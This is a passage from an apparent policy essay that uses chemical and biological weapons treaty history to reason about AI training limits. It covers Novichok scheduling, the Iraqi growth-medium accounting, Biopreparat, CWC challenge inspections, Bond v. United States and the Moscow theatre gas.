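In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two Novichok families to Schedule 1. Russia responded in November with a list of five groups. Two were narrower versions of the Western families, and a third was a single additional Novichok. The fourth consisted of carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War but never developed. Each side was therefore asking to list chemicals from the other's past research. The fifth group consisted of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks.

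In early 2019, the Executive Council recommended the Western proposal but not the Russian one, and Russia then blocked the recommendation with a formal objection. In September, Russia dropped the fifth group of chemicals from its proposal after OPCW staff found that they did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1. In November, a conference of all the parties approved both proposals by consensus.

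The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) lists the four new entries, which took effect on 7 June 2020, more than two years after the attack on Skripal. This was the first change to the schedules since the convention entered into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

Adding Novichoks to Schedule 1 changed what states had to report. Before the amendment took effect on 7 June 2020, a laboratory could study these agents for defence without the Schedule 1 rules applying to them. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state had until 2 October 2020 to declare any undeclared facility that was already working on them and planned to continue in 2021. The OPCW would then inspect the facility as soon as possible.

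The new duties covered only continuing and future work. Costanzi and Koblentz note that states did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. A month after the British accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute branch at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated.

The new entries also left gaps. The schedule lists Russia's additional Novichok as a single molecule, without its close relatives, and omits another family that Mirzayanov described. Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that this could allow somebody to develop variants outside the list. In August 2020, two months after the amendment took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent but survived. In October, the OPCW reported that the substance was similar in structure to two of the newly listed entries but was not on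 any schedule.

The drafters put a general purpose criterion behind the lists because an attacker could change a listed molecule enough that the lists no longer covered it. Under the criterion, poisoning people with the altered chemical is still illegal. Kelle recommended that the parties reaffirm and clarify the criterion at their next review conference, because a list can only partly implement a general ban.

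### Chlorine in Syria

A well-known agent can also be missing from the lists. Chlorine fits two of the considerations in the guidelines for Schedule 3, since armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in large commercial quantities. But the guidelines only set out what the parties should consider, and do not require them to list every chemical that fits. Chlorine is one of the world's most common industrial chemicals, and listing it would have brought its larger producers into the declaration system. The rules for unscheduled organic chemicals don't cover chlorine either, because it contains no carbon, so a plant can make any amount of it without a declaration.

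After a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, people again asked whether chlorine was a chemical weapon. Arms Control Law answered that chlorine is one when somebody releases it to harm or kill, whatever its ordinary industrial uses.

This meant that the ban still applied to Syria after it joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, which the OPCW helped to destroy. Syria could not reasonably have been required to give up chlorine as well, because it needed chlorine to treat water. A state that kept chlorine for civilian purposes could turn some of it into a weapon at any time, as the commander does in the waterworks example, and inspections of declared sites would not have given warning.

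Working out who had used it took years. The convention's routine system had no procedure for naming a culprit, so the parties set up the Investigation and Identification Team within the OPCW. In January 2023, the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped the chlorine cylinders at Douma. Syria and Russia rejected the finding. Enforcement had already stalled by the time of the attack. According to Arms Control Law in March 2018, the quarrel over Syria's use of chemical weapons was blocking effective action in the UN Security Council and dividing the OPCW's Executive Council.

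### Epibatidine

Navalny died in a Russian prison colony in February 2024. On 14 February 2026, five European governments announced that he had been killed with a different kind of poison, epibatidine, which is not on any of the Convention's schedules. According to the *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), analysis of samples from his body had "conclusively confirmed" the presence of the toxin, which occurs naturally in South American poison dart frogs but not in Russia. The Swedish government's version, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), adds that national laboratories did the analyses.

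The five governments were less certain about the cause of death than about the toxin. They called poisoning "highly likely" given the reported symptoms and the toxin's potency. They blamed Russia because Navalny died in its custody, which gave it the means, motive and opportunity. They accused it of breaching both the CWC and the BWC, and informed the OPCW's director-general the same day.

Reuters' *European allies say Navalny was poisoned by dart frog toxin* (2026) reports that Moscow, which had attributed the death to natural causes, dismissed the finding as a "Western propaganda hoax". Russia then sent the OPCW a formal note rejecting the accusations, according to The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения*. Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, argued that the organisation could not discuss toxins such as epibatidine because they fall under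 the BWC rather than the CWC.

The argument is weak on the text, because the CWC's definition also covers natural poisons and Schedule 1 has included ricin and saxitoxin from the beginning. Laboratories can also synthesise epibatidine without frogs. According to The Insider, staff of a Russian state institute for organic chemistry, which earlier investigations had linked to Novichoks, published a method in 2013. But the argument would have helped Russia in practice if others had accepted it, because it would have moved the case from a treaty with an inspectorate to one without. Even a broadly worded ban leaves room for disputes over which institution may hear a case.

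The criterion again established only that such a poisoning was illegal. The five governments' case rests on samples and on the inference that nobody else could have reached Navalny. According to The Insider, his family had taken the samples out of Russia. Britain later sanctioned two Russian researchers over the toxin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*.

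The Salisbury, Douma and prison colony cases all became public only after somebody had used the chemical, and the victims' bodies were part of the evidence. This matters more for AI than their other similarity, because a forbidden training run may leave only a model on somebody's disk.

### Why others refused limits for biological weapons

The BWC has no schedules, quantity limits, inspectors or compulsory declarations. In 1994, its parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol to strengthen it. Ward (2004), whose account of the talks in *The BWC Protocol* is openly hostile to Russia, writes that Russia agreed to negotiate only on condition that the talks covered "definitions of terms and objective criteria".

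Russia's stated argument was that the convention had never defined its key terms. In 1995, Russia proposed definitions for more than a dozen of them, including "biological weapon", "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict". A Canadian delegate asked, with heavy irony, whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention only because it did not know what the words meant.

Russia also wanted threshold quantities for germs and toxins. A facility that held less than the threshold would have been presumed to comply with the convention, and one that held more would have been presumed to be in breach. The group was already drawing up a list of agents for declarations. Russia wanted this list to be definitive, while others saw it as a set of examples.

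Ward objects that the proposals would have created "safe harbors", where nobody could challenge work with a hostile aim. If the threshold for a toxin had been five grams, a military laboratory keeping four grams for assassinations would have been presumed innocent, and even a government with a copy of the order would have had to overcome that presumption first. Twenty laboratories with four grams each would have had the same protection, unless the protocol also added up their stocks. The definitive list would have protected anyone working on an unlisted agent. Ward reads Article I as already depending on intent, so he thinks the proposals would have replaced the purpose test with numbers.

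Others had reason to suspect Russia's motives. In 1992, President Yeltsin had admitted to offensive biological work in Sverdlovsk, where people had caught anthrax near a secret Soviet facility in 1979. In the protocol talks, the Russian delegation returned to the old Soviet explanation that tainted meat had caused the outbreak. Ward infers from this history and Russia's other proposals that Russia was protecting a continuing weapons programme. The objection to safe harbours holds even if Russia was sincere.

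There was still a case for numerical limits. Goldblat complained that the parties to the BWC had never agreed how much of an agent each purpose requires, so an accuser has nothing to compare a stock against. The Russian proposal would have set a threshold and presumed guilt above it, so the holder of a large stock would have had to explain it. The problem was that the proposal also presumed innocence below the threshold. Negotiators could have dropped that presumption and kept the other. Even then, a threshold would have been less useful for germs than for chemicals, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample.

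The talks failed in 2001. The United States withdrew its support on 25 July, although Ward thinks the talks would have reached an impasse anyway. The BWC kept its broad ban and still has no system of declarations to show where a breach might be. The CWC does set quantity limits, but a plant below them is exempt only from the declaration requirements and is still bound by the prohibition.

Most proposed compute thresholds for AI work more like the lower half of the Russian proposal. Training below the threshold is lawful whatever its aim, unless another rule forbids it. A drafter who wanted the Convention's arrangement instead would have to state alongside the threshold that staying below it does not by itself make training lawful.

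## How can a prohibited purpose be proved before a weapon is used?

Even if staying below a limit is no defence, an accuser still has to show what the holder wanted the material for. In Salisbury, Douma and the Russian prison colony, investigators started from the victims. Proving a forbidden purpose from possession alone is much rarer. The best-documented case comes from Iraq in the 1990s, where UN inspectors exposed a biological weapons programme largely by asking what had happened to a shipment of food for bacteria.

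The inspectors' authority came from the UN Security Council, not the BWC. Iraq signed that treaty in 1972 but ratified it only about two decades later, and Yang (2014), in *Biological Inspections in Iraq*, points out that it has no provisions for such inspections anyway. After Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, the Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. Iraq had to declare everything relevant, and the inspectors could go anywhere at any time. But they faced the question in Article I of the BWC, whether what Iraq held had a peaceful justification.

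### Thirty-nine tonnes

Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, while a plant making germs for weapons needs tonnes. In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing agency, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, imported nearly 39 tonnes. Iraq said the agency had bought it for hospital laboratories on behalf of the Ministry of Health. But by Iraq's own declarations, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year in total, according to the inspectors' April 1995 report to the Security Council (United Nations, 1995).

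This is the same calculation as for the waterworks in the chlorine example, but with real figures. At 200 kilograms a year, the 39 tonnes imported in 1988 would have lasted the hospitals 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four to five years, in which time the hospitals would have used at most one tonne. Iraq had supplied the figure for its own needs, so the inspectors did not need the agreed quantities that Goldblat found missing from the BWC.

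Iraq replied that the order was a one-off mistake. A clerk might conceivably have added extra zeros, so the inspectors examined the rest of the transaction.

- Iraq had bought large quantities of only a few types of medium. They did not include the ones hospitals use most, but they were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.
- Medium spoils quickly once somebody opens the package, so hospitals normally receive it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram. These imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.
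- The Ministry of Health had gone on ordering small packs through its own import office. It bought kilogram quantities of two media only months after the other agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same ones.
- The inspectors learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, so the mistake would have had to happen more than once.

Inspectors could find only about 22 of the 39 tonnes of growth medium, still stored in large packages. Iraq claimed that it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. This would mean that Iraq had sent none to hospitals in areas without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had sent the looted hospitals replacements, although Iraq had tonnes of the same medium in good condition in its stores. Iraq produced documents to show that a ministry warehouse had received the shipment,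 then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

*Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, The Trench's summary of a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives a total of 42 tonnes because it counts all imports before 1991.

### What the sites and the suppliers added

The inspectors had already visited Al Hakam, the factory south-west of Baghdad that used much of the medium and was Iraq's main plant for making biological agents. According to the United Nations' *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003), Iraq cleaned up the sites of its programme between June and August 1991, before the first biological inspectors arrived. By then Al Hakam was producing, or trying to produce, yeast for animal feed. The inspectors noted that some of the sites they visited in 1991 and 1992 could serve civilian or weapons purposes, but found no conclusive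 evidence that any site Iraq had declared as civilian had made weapons. Al Hakam kept operating, and expanded, until 1995.

The medium gave the inspectors a reason to look at the plant again. Its animal house had costly filters on the air going in and out, which are unnecessary for making feed but would be useful for experiments with infected animals. Iraq had built the plant in great secrecy and let no foreign contractor or supplier visit it. It had also put a false destination on the certificate for an imported fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria. Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, thought the tanks were too small for the protein Iraq claimed to be making. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *The inspections maze*, that most makers of such protein scoff at anything below 100,000 litres, whereas tanks of 2,000 to 5,000 litres suit weapons work.

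The import agency had also bought a dryer that could turn bacteria into particles of 1 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre, a size that spreads well as a weapon. Iraq said the dryer was for making a biological pesticide, which does not need particles of that size. The agency had also tried to order strains of anthrax known to be particularly suitable for weapons. Iraq denied this, but the supplier confirmed it.

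Much of this evidence came from outside Iraq, which could destroy its own purchase records but not the sellers'. JTA's *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession* (1998), relaying an investigation by The New York Times, reports that UNSCOM wrote to a handful of governments in December 1994 asking what they knew about biological sales to Iraq. Israel supplied papers on a British company's sale of ten tons of growth medium.

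### How Iraq came to confess

Even this was not proof. In April 1995 the inspectors concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials for weapons and had used some of them for that purpose. Iraq eventually confessed because it needed the inspectors' approval to get relief from UN trade sanctions and an oil embargo, which it could not expect while the biological question stayed open. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, an account of the inspections, reports that at least two members of the Security Council had begun pressing for an end to the trade sanctions in March 1995, but that the evidence about the medium convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

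The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995) reports that in late May the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, offered to address the biological question if the inspectors would close the chemical and missile files. They did not, but on 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive programme and to producing large quantities of two agents. It still denied having put them into weapons. The inspectors suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to account for the 17 tonnes of missing medium. If so, the need to explain that medium limited what Iraq could claim even when it confessed.

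On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes for years, defected to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq withdrew the declaration it had just made and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August an Iraqi general sent the inspectors to a farm where a locked chicken house held more than half a million pages of documents, and Iraq blamed Kamel for hiding it all.

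Iraq admitted to making the agents five weeks before Kamel defected, although people often credit his defection with exposing the programme. The accounts and the suppliers' evidence had already established production, and the defection revealed the weapons.

In June 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had done most of what the Council required on chemical weapons. The papers from August showed that Iraq had made the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale and had worked on it continuously from at least May 1985 to December 1990. Iraq had declared only laboratory work in 1987 and 1988. Inspectors had not discovered this in four years in the country with almost unlimited access.

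### The accounts that never closed

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons, along with much of the evidence that it had done so, and inspectors could not tell what it had destroyed from what it had hidden. In a report published with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), UNSCOM wrote that it could not draw up a balance for biological materials at all, because neither side of the account had a firm basis.

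Iraq had demanded in August 1998 that the inspectors either show that it still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused because the Council had put the burden of disclosure on Iraq, which controlled the basic information. Without that burden, Iraq could have left the question about the hospitals unanswered. But the burden also meant that Iraq could not clear itself after it had burned the records. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, calls proving a negative "mission impossible" in many cases.

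*The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a later congressional report, records that the US intelligence estimate of 2002 listed Iraq's stored biological material as unresolved by UNSCOM's accounting. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 but found no stocks of biological weapons when they searched. Kamel had told the inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Although the missing 17 tonnes of medium were good evidence of why Iraq had bought it in 1988, they were poor evidence of what Iraq had in 2002.

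### A programme inside civilian institutes

The Soviet Union ran a far larger programme for almost two decades while it was a party to the BWC and one of the treaty's three depositary governments. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. Part of the network did work on vaccines, antibiotics and other medical products, while the rest developed germs for war and prepared to mass-produce them.

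Outsiders mainly suspected military sites. After the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, which killed more than 60 people, the United States blamed an accident at a Soviet weapons facility. Some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation of tainted meat plausible, since anthrax does occur in livestock. The question stayed open until after the Soviet collapse. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility.

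People who had worked in the civilian network exposed it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He described the organisation's size and its real task, including work on antibiotic-resistant plague. The British and American governments then confronted the Soviet leadership privately, and in January 1991 experts from both countries toured four institutes. They saw equipment, such as chambers for testing aerosols, that seemed out of place in civilian research. Their hosts gave innocent explanations or none. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, had helped to receive the visitors. He moved to the United States in 1992 and later described how his staff had prepared the sites to mislead them.

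Article I of the BWC outlawed the Soviet biological weapons program but did not help anyone find it. The Soviet Union did not have to declare how much growth medium its institutes bought or how many vaccines they made, so there were no figures to compare. Each laboratory had a plausible peaceful purpose, and its real purpose was set out in secret orders. The treaty also gave Western governments no right to inspect the sites, and they got into four of them only by agreement, after a defector had told them where to go.

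Once the evidence existed, though, the clause made the Soviet position indefensible. No one could argue that a civilian institute was allowed to grow weapons-grade plague because the strain was not on a list or the tanks were below a size limit. President Yeltsin admitted to the work in 1992 and ordered it to end. That September, Russia agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and foreign experts never got into the main military laboratories.

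### What the chemical convention offers an accuser

A government that suspects another party to the CWC of violating the treaty has three options: asking questions, demanding an inspection or, after an attack, seeking an investigation.

Under Article IX, one party may question another directly about its compliance, and the other has ten days to reply. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) lists further steps. The questioning party may ask the OPCW's Executive Council to obtain a clarification, and the Council can set up a group of experts to examine the available information. A government under suspicion may also ask the Council to help resolve the doubts.

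In October 2021, 45 parties used the clarification procedure to put formal questions to Russia about the nerve agent used on Navalny the year before. Russia replied on time, largely with counter-questions, and the exchange settled nothing. Governments must answer such requests, but the procedure cannot ensure that they answer truthfully.

A challenge inspection is the stronger tool, because the accused government has no right to refuse it. It works as follows.

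1. A party sends a request to the Executive Council and the director-general, naming the place and the suspected breach. The place can be anywhere on another party's territory.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. That takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes out of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part.
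3. The accused government learns of the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
4. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival, and let them in within 108. Meanwhile they may monitor vehicles that leave.
5. Inside, the government may manage their access. It can cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.
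6. The inspectors have 84 hours unless both sides agree on more. The Council then reviews their report and decides whether somebody has broken the treaty or abused the right to ask.

Most Council decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds in favour, but a challenge inspection goes ahead unless an overwhelming majority votes against it. An accused government therefore could not block one with the support of only a dozen Council members.

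No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997, despite suspected breaches. The US State Department has for years published findings that Russia, Iran and others are in breach. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain accused Russia of keeping an undeclared programme but did not ask to inspect a site.

The steps suggest why governments hold back from requesting an inspection. The accused can have five days between the first notice and the inspectors' entry, which is too little time to dismantle a factory but enough to remove a few grams of a chemical from a laboratory. The accuser has to name a place, which may reveal how it knows. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can cite their report against every later accusation, and it may request an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's country. The first request after decades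 of disuse would also look hostile, and more so with each year that passes. Quiet diplomacy avoids these risks, as do public accusations and sanctions, which do not depend on what an inspector finds.

The third tool, an investigation of alleged use, can begin only after an alleged attack. The OPCW's inspectors then interview witnesses and collect samples to establish whether a chemical weapon was used and, if possible, where it came from. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, describe a similar power of the UN secretary-general, which also covers biological weapons and can reach countries outside the CWC. In 2013, UN experts acting under this power confirmed that sarin had been fired at the Damascus suburb of Ghouta before Syria joined the CWC.

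These tools leave it to routine inspectors to look for a hidden purpose behind possession, and Trapp doubts they can do it the way nuclear inspectors do. Chemicals are more numerous and harder to count than missiles, so most chemical inspections are more like risk assessment and spot checks than accountancy. The Iraqi calculation worked for one unusual product with a small, known civilian demand.

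### Complaints under the biological convention

The BWC gives an accuser much less. Under Article V, the parties agree to consult one another about any problem, and any party can call a formal meeting of all parties. Cuba did so in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had scattered crop-eating insects over the island. The United States replied that the aircraft had released smoke to signal its position. The meeting and the written comments that followed led to no conclusion.

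Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention allows a party to complain to the UN Security Council, which may open an investigation. The complaint has to include all possible evidence. Every party must cooperate with an investigation, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto one, which protects them and their allies.

Russia used both articles in 2022, a few months after invading Ukraine, to allege that the United States was financing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories were part of an American programme that began as an effort to secure weapons materials left over from the Soviet Union and now supports public health laboratories. Russia presented documents it said it had captured, pointed to the pathogens the laboratories held and cited an American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes. The United States and Ukraine replied that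 the laboratories studied diseases to detect and control them.

The parties met in Geneva in September 2022 under Article V and reached no agreed conclusion. Russia then filed a complaint under Article VI, the first in the treaty's history, and proposed that the 15 members of the Security Council form a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

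Public health laboratories normally hold pathogens, so Russia needed evidence for its complaint that the types or amounts did not fit that work, and most of the Council was not persuaded that it had any. The BWC also had no neutral inspectorate to send to the laboratories, so an honest complaint with weak evidence would have had the same outcome as an invented one.

Attempts to fill this gap failed in 2001 but have since resumed. In December 2022 the BWC's review conference set up a working group to propose ways to strengthen the treaty, including compliance and verification measures, some of them possibly binding. It asked the group to finish before the next review conference, due no later than 2027, and preferably by the end of 2025. By the end of its sixth session, in August 2025, the group had not agreed on a package of measures.

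In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data the system would use or who would have to provide them. The BWC still has no verification system. Software might well have matched the sale of ten tons of growth medium to an Iraqi front agency faster than UNSCOM did, but it would have needed the invoices, and BWC parties have no duty to hand over such records.

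### Four kinds of evidence

In both cases, governments and inspectors established a forbidden purpose using some combination of material balances, purchase records, building features, internal documents, and information from insiders.

A material balance compares what somebody acquired with what the stated purpose would use. It works only if the product has limited lawful demand and the suspect has to account for it. It can show that the declared purpose is false, but investigators need other evidence to establish the real one. In Iraq, a material balance showed that bacterial growth medium was not for hospitals, and inspectors concluded that it was for anthrax from the type of medium and the equipment bought with it.

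Purchase records are harder to falsify, because the seller and the seller's bank keep copies. United Nations (2006), a summary of the inspectors' experience, says that bank accounts and invoices helped to map the network behind Iraq's weapons. Iraq tried to obscure its purchases for Al Hakam by issuing contracts in the names of other agencies, according to the United Nations' *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005). Purchase records reveal less about a programme that makes its own supplies or buys them in ordinary amounts.

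Buildings are the easiest evidence to explain away, as the visitors to Al Hakam in 1991 and to Biopreparat's institutes found. They became stronger evidence once inspectors knew what the site had bought. From then on, ordinary operating data was useful too. The UN required monthly records from Al Hakam, including its raw material orders and water consumption.

Insiders and internal documents provide the most direct evidence of purpose. Iraq coached staff before inspectors interviewed them, but contradictions in their statements still showed inspectors where to look next. Routine documents also helped. In 1992 inspectors found a diagram on an office wall that showed a military construction company's projects, including chemical and biological plants, and in 1995 a telephone directory helped them work out which establishments reported to which. But defections are unpredictable and can come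 late. Pasechnik defected about fifteen years after the Soviet programme had expanded, and Kamel after four years of inspections.

UNMOVIC concluded that a state cannot hide an entire programme from comprehensive inspections. But that conclusion comes from a programme that needed tonnes of growth medium, a purpose-built factory and hundreds of bombs and warheads, under an inspection regime that few governments would accept voluntarily. As a programme shrinks, its purchases and buildings look more ordinary, and its stocks begin to fit the lawful need. The pharmacist with one stolen vial leaves no discrepancy to calculate, and a site with sixteen AI chips wouldn't either. Unless many such sites can be linked, an accuser would need someone who knew what the sites were for.

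## When does a purpose test catch too much or too little?

If the law is unclear about which purposes it forbids, even a full confession doesn't settle a case. The CWC's definition of a chemical weapon covers an irritant that a jealous wife spreads on a door knob, but governments argued for nearly two decades over whether the treaty allows police to gas a theatre full of hostages. The door knob case arose because national law extends the treaty's prohibitions to private persons.

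### From governments to individuals

The CWC binds states, so it would not by itself make it a crime for a private person to keep nerve agent. Article VII therefore requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do. The party must enforce this with criminal penalties, which must also apply to its citizens abroad.

Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that a national law meets the duty to implement the treaty only if it is as broad as the treaty's own ban. If a legislature outlawed only the scheduled chemicals, prosecutors could do nothing about an unlisted poison. The simplest solution is to copy the definition in Article II, as India did, according to the text on the legal database Indian Kanoon.

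Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it an offence, punishable by life imprisonment, to use, make, possess or transfer a chemical weapon. It has the same exception for permitted purposes as the treaty. Sims notes that Section 37 applies the Act to public servants exactly as it does to everyone else. Supporters of the section wanted to stop defence scientists, soldiers and ministers from pleading government service as an excuse. The government added it after a public debate on the draft law, in which supporters could point to similar clauses in Australia and Canada.

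Because the Act covers possession, the police can intervene before anyone is harmed. In 2003 British prosecutors brought charges under it after officers reported traces of ricin in a north London flat. Later tests found no ricin, and nobody was convicted under the Act.

Many governments were slow to pass such laws. Sims reports that by February 2003, almost six years after the convention took effect, 82 parties (55 per cent) had told the OPCW what legislation they had. Only 42 had laws that covered all the key areas.

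### Bond v. United States

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and ordered from Amazon a vial of potassium dichromate, which photographers use in printing. Both can kill in high enough doses, but nobody disputed that she wanted only to give Haynes an uncomfortable rash.

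Over the next seven months Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob. They were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them all but once, when she slightly burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. The local police took no action on her complaints and eventually told her to call the post office. Postal inspectors put up cameras, which filmed Bond stealing an envelope and stuffing potassium dichromate into the muffler of Haynes's car.

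Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and, according to the American Society of International Law, with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) records that she pleaded guilty, reserved her right to appeal and received a six-year prison sentence.

The chemical weapon charges came under Section 229 of the federal criminal code, which Congress enacted in 1998 to carry out the convention. The section copies the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical and its exception for peaceful purposes. Both of Bond's chemicals met that definition, and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. Her lawyers argued that "peaceful" should mean "not warlike", which would have put a domestic quarrel outside the law. The appeals court rejected this, although it found the law's breadth "striking" because it covered chemicals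 found in every kitchen cupboard in America.

In June 2014, in *Bond v. United States*, all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to overturn the chemical weapon conviction, but only six agreed on the reason. Chief Justice Roberts began with the division of powers between the federal government and the states, under which the states punish ordinary assaults. The Court does not read a federal law as taking over that job unless Congress has clearly said so.

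Congress had written a definition with no obvious gaps, and it seemed to cover what Bond did. Roberts answered that the definition was so improbably broad for something called a "chemical weapon" that the mismatch made the law ambiguous. The law's severe penalties and its origin in a treaty about warfare and terrorism supported the same conclusion. He therefore turned to the ordinary meaning of the words, which he said depends on both the chemical and the circumstances. Bond's chemicals might be chemical weapons if somebody used them to poison a city's water supply, but no ordinary speaker would call what she did the use of a chemical weapon.

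In Roberts's best-known illustration, a parent whose children will not clean the goldfish tank considers poisoning the fish with a few drops of vinegar. Under the government's reading, that parent would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. Roberts also noted that prosecutors had used Section 229 in only a handful of cases, most of them involving terrorist plots or extremely dangerous substances, and that Pennsylvania could have charged Bond with assault.

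Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win but thought the majority had rewritten the law. He argued that the statute defined "chemical weapon", so the term's ordinary meaning was irrelevant, and that Bond's conduct met the definition. He would have held that Congress had no constitutional power to punish a local assault merely because a treaty dealt with the subject. He also objected that the majority had turned a "merely broad" Act into one that was "broad and unintelligible", leaving people unable to tell what was a crime. For example, if the Act no longer covered household detergent, it was unclear whether it covered putting detergent in a neighbourhood water fountain.

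Scalia has the better argument about the wording. The treaty's definition sets no minimum potency, quantity or seriousness, and the statute repeats that definition. Roberts doubted that the countries that ratified the treaty had cared about "anything like Bond's common law assault", but he expressly declined to decide what the treaty covers. The judgment narrowed only the American statute, which may now fall short of the standard Sims set. State assault laws cover most poisoners, but an assault case normally requires at least an attempt, while the convention already bans possession.

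The definition sets no minimums, which makes it hard to evade but also too broad. Any minimum would have given evaders a line to stay under, but without one the definition covers even vinegar and a chemical smeared on a door knob. This does little harm between governments, since none would accuse another over a burned thumb. It matters much more when the same words are in a criminal code, as the words of a ban on AI training might be, because only prosecutors' good judgment then protects harmless conduct. Prosecutors showed poor judgment in Bond's case, and the courts did not correct the result until 2014.

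### Gas in a Moscow theatre

In October 2002 armed Chechen separatists seized a Moscow theatre and held about 900 people hostage. After three days Russian forces released an anaesthetic gas into the building and stormed it. *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* (Shang, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2021) reports that most of the hostages were freed, but that the chemicals killed more than 120 of them. Russia's health minister said the gas was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid, but Russia has never fully identified it. A British defence laboratory later concluded that it was a mixture of two anaesthetics, carfentanil and remifentanil.

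Both are toxic chemicals under Article II, so their use was lawful only under one of the permitted purposes. Rescuing hostages from gunmen in one's own capital looks like law enforcement, which is one of those purposes. But the convention doesn't define law enforcement or say which chemicals police may use. CBW Events, a series of daily reports from the treaty meetings, explains that the negotiators left such ambiguities in deliberately because they needed them to agree on the whole text. That vagueness also made it possible for Russia to invoke the exception.

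The type-and-quantity test still applied, and governments eventually used it. Switzerland raised the subject at the OPCW in 2008, according to its ambassador in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021). On 1 December 2021, the conference of the parties adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). It covers chemicals that act mainly on the brain and spinal cord, as anaesthetics and opioids do, and declares that releasing them as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

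The reasoning came from the OPCW's scientific advisers. An anaesthetist can give one patient a measured dose and watch the effect, but a gas spreads unevenly through a room and people react to it differently. Police who need everybody unconscious within moments have to use a lot of it, so the margin between a dose that works and a dose that kills can be very small. The decision does not cover other ways of delivering these chemicals, such as darts, or their use for other permitted purposes. Because it rests on the present state of science, the advisers were also asked to keep the subject under review.

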